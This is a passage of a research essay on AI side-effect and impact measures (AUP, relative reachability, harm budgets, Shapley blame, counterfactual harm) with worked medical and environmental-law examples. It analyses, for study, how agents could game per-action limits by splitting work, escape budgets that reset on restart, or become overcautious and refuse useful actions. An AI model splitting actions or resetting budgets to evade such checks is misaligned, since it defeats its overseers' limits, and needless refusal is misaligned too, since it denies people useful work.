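AUP reduced side effects in every task and lowered reward only in the second, where the AUP agent also took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for the ordinary agent. In separate trials on the first task, an agent with AUP's standard settings earned 98% of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. A somewhat larger weight made the agent more cautious, and at even larger weights it stopped moving.

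The researchers also tried a cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the starting state. On boards where little changed by itself, this often prevented more damage than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward. In the third task, where new yellow cells kept appearing, that agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. One would expect this weakness from a starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself.

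The results are weaker evidence about additive agents than the tasks suggest, because the agents could destroy cells as well as create them. They could also disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it, since cells next to an agent stop changing. The side-effect score combined all these kinds of damage, so we can't tell whether an agent that could only create cells would have done much less harm or almost as much. The researchers also tested the agents on the same boards used for training, and side effects tended to rise as the number of boards grew.

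### Good effects and bad effects

SafeLife counts any change to the green cells as bad, but in other settings some side effects are welcome. The 2021 critique by Lindner and colleagues centres on this difference.

The main example is an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for output and loses some for every kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would produce. Several reactions make the product. One gives off a small amount of toxic waste, and another gives off a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen. The AI picks the toxic reaction because it produces less waste. Changing the weight of the penalty does not help. If the weight is high, the plant shuts down, and if it is low, the plant may still release poison. The AI would also pass up a free way of capturing carbon dioxide, because that too would change the environment.

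The flag example has the same problem. Suppose the assistant earns the same reward $\rho$ for every correct flag. Flags that lead to pointless surgery and flags that save lives both score 0.6. No value of $\beta$ makes the assistant file only the life-saving flags, because it files both kinds if $\rho$ is greater than $0.6\beta$ and neither if $\rho$ is smaller.

Adding the patient's health to the description does not solve this. Suppose that without a flag, the tumour kills the patient at the next step, which adds a fourth state, D. In the baseline, D has already happened, but after surgery the assistant can no longer reach it. The other three states are at least as reachable with the flag as without it, so the score is $(1-0.1)/4=0.225$. The flag that saves a life still carries a penalty because relative reachability counts death from the tumour as a lost option. The designer could give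 D a weight of zero, and in 2018 Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning such weights from human feedback. But somebody then has to say which outcomes matter, and an impact measure was meant to avoid that work.

Supporters of impact measures can answer that the measures are designed to ignore whether an effect is good or bad. Arbital points out that a measure would lose the simplicity that made it attractive if it had to distinguish acceptable effects from bad ones. Naiff and Goel argue that people who disagree about what is good often agree about what is a big change. Their example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a big change. On this view, the task reward specifies which changes are worth making.

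This defence works well for a robot that carries boxes, because nearly all of its large side effects are bad. It works much less well for a medical assistant, which is meant to have large effects on patients. To distinguish the life-saving flag from the pointless one, the task reward would have to reflect which tumours are dangerous, and doctors often cannot tell.

Lindner and colleagues' second criticism is that doing nothing may not be safe. If an AI driving a car on a motorway does nothing, it probably crashes. The crash is then part of the baseline, so the measure doesn't penalize the agent for harm the crash would have caused anyway. Krakovna and colleagues had argued in 2020 that the baseline is only meant to represent what happens by default, and that bad things that would have happened without the agent are not its side effects. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but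 it gives little protection once people depend on the agent. If doctors rely on the assistant to check prescriptions, it is dangerous for the assistant to do nothing for a night, yet the measure gives this a perfect score.

Rollouts raise a similar difficulty because they project a future in which the agent never acts again. An agent that plans to jump is penalized as though it will not land properly. In the flag example, an assistant that intends to withdraw its flag at the next step receives a penalty of 0.6 for an operation that will not take place. Lindner and colleagues suggest basing the rollout on the agent's actual plan instead. The flag would then score zero, provided the assistant kept to its plan.

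They also doubt that designers can find the right weight safely. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it step by step until the agent becomes useful. But the range of weights that make an agent both useful and safe may be narrow, and a single step could skip it. The problem is worse in chaotic systems such as the weather, where every action eventually changes almost everything. Moving about normally may then incur as large a penalty as causing a hurricane.

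One of their suggestions avoids much of this. Instead of reducing the agent's reward, a high score could prompt the agent to ask a person, who can tell good effects from bad ones. Arbital similarly proposes that the AI list the largest expected effects of a plan for its operators to check. At the practice, a score of 0.6 would send the flag to a second doctor before anyone operated. This still depends on the assistant predicting the surgery and the second doctor having time to review the flag.

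### Work since 2025

A more recent experiment tested an agent that could help someone only by causing a side effect. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based it on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their simulated agent earned reward only for reaching a goal quickly. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the direct path to the goal.

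| What the agent was trained on | Vats left intact | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Task reward and side-effect penalty | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Task reward, penalty and empathy term | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The first agent smashed whatever was in its way, so it rescued people only by accident, and it rescued nobody when the trapped person was off to one side. With the side-effect penalty, the agent left the vat intact and the person inside. It behaved well only after the researchers specified whose interests to count, by adding an empathy term that rewarded it for improving the trapped person's situation. The agent estimated that improvement from its own experience of getting stuck in vats. With all three terms, it also left 99.2% of vats intact when nobody was inside, so it had not simply learned to smash vats. Smashing a vat is not an additive action, but impact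 measures score it in the same way as the flag that leads to life-saving surgery.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method that first rules out actions that would do unacceptable harm to the people they affect, then lets the agent pursue its own objective using only the actions that remain. This prevents the agent from making up for harming someone by doing well at its task, which it could do if the harm were only a penalty subtracted from its reward.

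AUP itself has been adapted to language-model agents, for which nobody can compute $Q_i$ exactly. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjust the weight while the agent works. Their penalty keeps the absolute difference:

$$\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

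where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. If every overseer thought that flagging a tumour was much *safer* than staying silent, the flag would still incur a large penalty. The agent would file it only if its own estimate of the benefit was larger.

Most developers of language-model agents have used other methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes several. ToolEmu, a testing system from 2024, has one language model imitate the tools that another is using, so that researchers can watch risky actions without real consequences. Progent, from 2025, limits each tool call to the permissions it needs. POLAR, from 2026, blocks calls that would be hard to reverse. This resembles relative reachability but does not require anyone to list every possible state. For additions, this kind of filter raises the same question that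 made the difference between 0 and 0.6 in the flag example. The assistant can quickly withdraw a flag, so the call looks easy to reverse unless the filter also predicts what the doctor will do.

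## Counting harm that builds up across steps and agents

An impact measure gives each action a score, and the simplest way to use the scores is to set a limit per action. Suppose the assistant at the medical practice may take any action that scores below 0.01, and each note it files scores 0.009. A hundred notes would all be allowed, even though their scores add up to 0.9. Such a limit also gives the assistant a reason to split up its work. A bulk change to a hundred records might score 0.9 and be blocked, while the same change made one record at a time would be allowed.

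### Adding up the steps

The obvious repair is to add up the scores. In a world that does not change by itself, a sum of stepwise scores cannot miss a large loss. Take relative reachability with the stepwise baseline. If the agent had skipped its latest action, everything would have stayed as it was, so the baseline for step $t$ is the previous state, $s_{t-1}$. For any one state $x$ that the agent could reach at the start, the losses over $n$ steps satisfy

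$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max\big(R(s_{t-1};x)-R(s_t;x),\,0\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(R(s_{t-1};x)-R(s_t;x)\big)=R(s_0;x)-R(s_n;x).$$

The inequality holds because replacing negative terms with zero can only raise a sum. The equality holds because all the intermediate terms cancel. The left side is never negative, so it is also at least $\max(R(s_0;x)-R(s_n;x),0)$. Averaging over all states gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_{RR}(s_t;s_{t-1})\;\ge\;d_{RR}(s_n;s_0).$$

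The right side is the total loss from start to finish. With the two vases from the previous section, breaking the first scores 1/2 and breaking the second scores 1/4. The sum is 3/4, which equals the score for going from two whole vases to none. The sum can exceed the total loss if an option becomes harder to reach, then easier, then harder again. A measure that counts gains as well as losses satisfies the same inequality, with absolute values in place of the maximum.

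The proof fails once the world changes by itself. In the flag example, the stepwise scores without rollouts were all zero, so their sum was zero too, even though the patient had an operation. Rollouts fix this only to the extent that the agent predicts the doctor correctly.

A running total of harm gives no warning when the harm begins only at a threshold. At Comair, the total would have stayed at zero until the scheduling program stopped. To get a warning, the airline would have had to count the entries and know how many the program could take.

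### A price or a cap

The sum can serve as a penalty or as a budget. With a penalty, the agent keeps acting as long as the reward for each step exceeds the penalty for that step. Suppose each note earns a reward of 1 and the weight $\beta$ is 50. Each note then incurs a penalty of $50\times0.009=0.45$, so the agent gains 0.55 by filing it. The gain is the same for the thousandth note as for the first. If $\beta$ is above about 111, the agent files no notes.

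A price works better when each addition does more damage than the one before, because the agent then stops at the point where the damage outweighs the reward. Pollution taxes use the same idea. But someone has to set the price correctly. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when regulators are unsure what it will cost to cut pollution, a fixed cap works better than a tax if damage rises steeply. A review team that can handle 100 reports but stops functioning at 101 is an extreme case.

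A budget is a cap of this kind. With a budget of 0.5 for the whole run, the assistant can file 55 notes, for a total of 0.495, and then has to stop. In an unchanging world, the inequality above guarantees that the measured loss from start to finish is also at most 0.5. The drawback is that the assistant can't file a 56th note, even if it would report a dangerous tumour. The practice could let the assistant ask a person for more budget when it runs out, but this helps only if someone has time to answer.

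A budget also limits only the effects that its measure includes. Suppose the assistant can file ten different notes but cannot remove any. Under relative reachability, the first note makes half of all possible states unreachable, so it scores 1/2. The second scores 1/4, and the tenth about 0.001. The tenth note takes a doctor as long to read as the first, so a budget in these units does not limit reading time.

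A budget also helps little if it resets whenever the agent restarts. An assistant that the practice restarts every morning with a daily budget of 0.5 could use 100 over 200 working days. The running total must be stored where the agent cannot reset it.

The method that Overman and Bayati built on AUP comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it covers the run, not the single action. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is the target rate, the total loss after $n$ actions is at most

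$$\alpha n+C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the length of the run. At a target of 5%, a thousand actions may include 50 complete failures, plus $C$, and ten thousand may include 500. So the guarantee limits the average and lets the total grow. Overman and Bayati themselves consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend checking individual actions for those.

### Eight agents and one review team

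A budget that works perfectly for each agent alone can still fail when there are several agents. Suppose a review team collapses if it receives more than 100 reports. If eight agents each file 20 reports, all within their own budgets, the team will collapse because it receives 160.

We could measure one agent's contribution by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. If we removed any one of the eight agents, the team would still receive 140 reports and collapse, so by this test each agent had no impact. An owner who wanted to avoid a penalty could exploit this by replacing one agent that files 160 reports with eight copies that file 20 each.

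One remedy is to score the group as if it were a single agent. Without the group there would have been no reports and no collapse, so the group bears the whole loss. If each agent needs its own score, the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the loss among them. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time in a random order, and charge the whole collapse to the agent whose reports take the total above 100. An agent's share is its average charge over all possible orders:

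$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{8!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{agents up to and including }i)-v(\text{agents before }i)\big],$$

where $v$ is 1 for a group that files more than 100 reports and 0 for any other. Five agents file exactly 100, so the sixth to arrive always causes the collapse. Each agent is sixth in one order out of eight, and its share is 1/8. Kagan's calculation about the butcher averages in a similar way, over what the other customers might do instead of over the order in which they come.

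Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, studied the same problem with robots. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the way for people. In their method, a central monitor calculates a penalty for the whole group and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it by acting differently. A constant in the formula gives every robot some of the blame, even one that could have changed nothing on its own. They chose this method over the Shapley value partly because the Shapley value requires checking every combination of agents, which means 256 combinations for eight agents and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

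The methods differ more when the agents file unequal numbers of reports. Suppose one agent files 90 and the other seven file 10 each, again 160 in total. If we treat filing nothing as each agent's alternative, the shares are as follows.

| Method | Each of eight equal agents | The agent that files 90 | Each agent that files 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/28 |
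| Rustagi and Saisubramanian | 1/8 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

The large agent files 56% of the reports. The Shapley value gives it 75% of the blame, because the small agents cannot overload the team without it. The robot method gives it only 22%, which seems too little for the one agent that could have prevented the collapse by itself.

Dividing the penalty into shares changes what the agents do. Suppose each of the eight equal agents gains 15 points by filing its reports, and the collapse loses the group 200. If the penalty is calculated by removing one agent at a time, none of the eight is penalized, so none has a reason to stop, and the group ends up 80 points down. With Shapley shares, each agent loses 25 points to gain 15, so one of them stops. The remaining seven would each lose about 29, so another stops, and this continues until five are left. They file 100 reports, which the team can handle,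 and the group gains 75 points.

Now suppose the collapse causes a loss of only 80. Each agent's share of the loss is 10, which is less than the 15 it earns by filing, so all eight keep filing and the group earns 40. If only five had filed, the group would still have earned 75. An overseer who scored the group as one agent would have five agents file in both cases.

The robots in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method prioritize their own tasks and reduce side effects only as far as those tasks allow. If each agent's task is to file 20 reports, dividing blame among the agents will not stop them from filing those reports.

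Scoring a group also requires someone who can see what all its members do. A company can count its own agents' actions, but the reports to curl came from strangers who did not know about one another, and no overseer could have divided the blame among them. The maintainers still closed the project to most reports for a month, and did not need to know who was responsible for the overload to do so. Limiting what comes in is the simplest protection against many senders, though, like any budget, it may shut out the most important report.

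### Small projects in environmental law

Governments faced this problem long before AI agents existed. By one count, the decisions of more than 400 federal, state and local agencies can affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before deciding on them, though it does not forbid harmful projects. From 1978, the rules for these studies defined cumulative impact. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Cumulative impact* (2010) defines it as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

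In July 2020, the council repealed this definition. Its replacement, in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Definitions* (2021), excluded effects that "would occur regardless of the proposed action". Under the same test, none of the eight agents was held responsible. Suppose seven factories already discharge 20 tonnes of waste each into a river whose fish die above 100 tonnes. The fish will die regardless of what an eighth factory does, so a study of the eighth could leave out their deaths. Under the 1978 definition, the study had to add the new factory's 20 tonnes to the existing 140.

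Cumulative effects returned to the rules in 2022, but in February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The council acted because President Trump had revoked the 1977 presidential order that gave it the power to bind other agencies, a reason unrelated to how harm adds up. The law remains, and each agency now writes its own procedures. According to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026), non-binding guidance from September 2025 advises agencies that NEPA does not require them to analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.

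Supporters of the change have a fair point about how long these studies take. The Supreme Court complained in May 2025 that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking more and more time and writing longer and longer studies. A study that has to consider everyone's past and future actions has no clear stopping point. An AI agent would have the same difficulty if it had to predict what every other agent would do before filing a note.

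European courts have focused on a narrower problem, the splitting of projects. European Union law requires an environmental assessment for many kinds of large project, and countries may set size thresholds for some of them. Ireland had exempted peat extraction on less than 50 hectares. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because many small extractions could together destroy a bog without any assessment. The court held that developers must not be able to escape the law by splitting projects, and that countries must consider the combined effect of several projects. In 2008, it applied the same principle to Madrid, which had divided the rebuilding of its ring road into separate projects, and left Spanish judges to decide whether those projects had to be assessed together.

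A rule against splitting would suit AI agents too. Someone who checks an agent's actions could treat all the notes that serve one instruction as a single action, however many the agent files. This is easier than adding up everything that everyone does, and it removes the incentive to split work. The rule would not have caught the eight agents if each had its own owner and instruction.

### Measuring harm to a person

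All these totals add up scores for change, and change can be good. A budget of 0.5 runs out just as fast on flags that save lives as on flags that lead to pointless surgery. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed measuring how much worse off a person is than they would have been if the agent had taken a stated default action. If the agent did $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

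$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\big(0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\big).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome that might have followed it, and $U$ is how well off the person is. The probability is conditional on what actually happened, since a patient's response to a drug is evidence of how they would have fared without it. The maximum sets the harm to zero when a person ends up better off, and the gain goes into a separate sum for benefit.

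Their main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 800 survive with either treatment.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 300 | 400 |
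| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0 | 100 |

If a death counts as a loss of 1, the expected harm per patient is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a doctor who looks only at average survival has no reason to prefer either. To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from its utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. They also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, where a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the effect by only 2%.

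This definition separates harm from change in the flag example. If surgery saves the patient's life, the flag causes no harm. If the tumour was harmless and the surgeon damages a nerve, the harm is the difference between the patient's life with the damage and without it. In the story of the water vat, smashing the vat does not harm the trapped child.

However, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. A trial of either treatment would show the same result, with 50% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients dying. From these figures alone, the share of patients whom the treatment killed could be anything from 0% to 20%. To tell the two treatments apart, researchers need to know how patients died, for example from the disease or from the drug. An AI that scores its own harm has to rely on a similar causal model, and someone has to check it.

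### Cascades, overdiagnosis and opportunity costs

Whether the formula counts a cascade depends on which effects the model includes. If a letter raises a false alarm and a UK Biobank volunteer has a needless operation they would not otherwise have had, the letter harmed the volunteer. But Richens and colleagues also offer a version that counts only effects along chosen causal paths. They apply it to a thief who steals Bob's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have. The plain formula shows no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs either way. The other version assumes the second thief would have done nothing even without the first theft, so it counts the first thief as having harmed Bob.

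A designer could use the same device to exclude everything that happens through a doctor's decision. The letter would then count as causing no harm, apart from any worry it caused directly. So choosing the settings means taking a side in the dispute over who is responsible for other people's responses.

The device does not help with the eight agents. The other seven did file their reports, and if we hold their behaviour fixed, the team would still have collapsed if the eighth had filed none, so each agent's counterfactual harm is zero. The formula gives a harm above zero only if we treat the group's 160 reports as one action, with no reports as the default. The same applies to a single agent whose notes build up over a year.

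Overdiagnosis counts as harm under this definition, even though the finding is correct. In the invented screening programme, surgery left about 80 people with harmless tumours permanently injured and saved ten lives. If we count a lasting injury as a tenth as bad as a death and ignore the smaller harms, the benefit is 10 and the harm is 8, so the programme does more good than harm. An agent that avoids harm with strength $\lambda$ compares 10 with $8(1+\lambda)$, and it rejects the programme if $\lambda$ is above 0.25. In the aripiprazole example, Richens and colleagues tried values of 10 and 100 for $\lambda$.

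If the agent rejects the programme, ten people die who would have lived. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general point that more people will usually die when policymakers give harm extra weight in this way. Someone who believes that doctors must above all avoid injuring patients may accept those deaths. But a designer who raises $\lambda$ to make an AI safer should know that doing so may lead to more deaths.

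For opportunity costs, the formula gives the answers suggested in the earlier discussion of Batman's golf clubs, as long as it covers everyone affected. If the default is doing nothing, displacement counts as harm but a missed chance does not. If the default is running a prescription check that the doctors rely on, spending the night tidying notes instead may also count as harm.

### Who chooses the default

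For Richens and colleagues, whether someone has done harm depends partly on the default used for comparison. If clinical guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, we naturally compare the outcome with what treatment 1 would have produced. If a passer-by gives nothing, the default is also to give nothing. The patient may die in both cases, but only the doctor has done harm. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026), which deals with treatment policies, likewise requires a reference policy because harm is always relative to something.

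This makes disputes hard to settle with the formula. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In one of its examples, Batman eats at a restaurant and leaves no tip. If the default is that waiters receive tips, he has harmed the waiter. Otherwise, he has only failed to benefit him. The causes and effects are the same as when he keeps the golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, for instance in cases of euthanasia. Richens and colleagues see the freedom to choose as an advantage, since no single default suits every case. That freedom suits a philosopher who wants to understand a judgement already made, but it is more of a concern when the company that sells an AI also chooses the default by which others judge it.

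A default that changes over time can also hide accumulated harm. Medical researchers often compare a new treatment with the one already in use. Suppose the assistant adds a minute of reading to each appointment every year, and the practice always takes last year's routine as the default. Each comparison shows only one extra minute, which may seem harmless. After ten years, doctors spend ten minutes of every appointment reading. A fixed default would show all ten, but the longer it stays fixed, the harder it becomes to say what would have happened under it.

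Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, find another problem with comparing options in pairs. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
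| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which is 3.5 for all three options if we use the ranks as scores.

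The circle arises because this rule counts how many patients do worse and ignores how much worse they do. The formula from Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. With one fixed default, it also gives every option a single score, so the options cannot form a circle. The objection is therefore a good reason not to measure harm by counting the people harmed, and another reason to keep the default fixed.

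The table compares these measures on each kind of harm. Impact scores use relative reachability, and counterfactual harm is measured against a default of doing nothing.

| Kind of harm | Limit per action | Penalty or budget for one agent's run | Penalty or budget for the group | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small losses from one agent | Misses it | Counts it; only a budget caps it | Counts it; only a budget caps it | Counts it if the run is one action |
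| Overload caused by many agents | Misses it | Misses it | Counts it if someone sees all the agents | Counts it if the group is one action |
| Cascade | Needs a forecast of people's responses | Needs the same forecast | Needs the same forecast | Counts it if the model includes people's responses |
| Overdiagnosis | Scores it like life-saving surgery | Scores it like life-saving surgery | Scores it like life-saving surgery | Counts it, but only as an estimate |
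| Displacement | Counts it only if the agent loses an option | Counts it only if the agent loses an option | Counts it only if the group loses an option | Counts it if the model includes the people who lose out |
| Missed chance | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it, unless the default is a duty to act |
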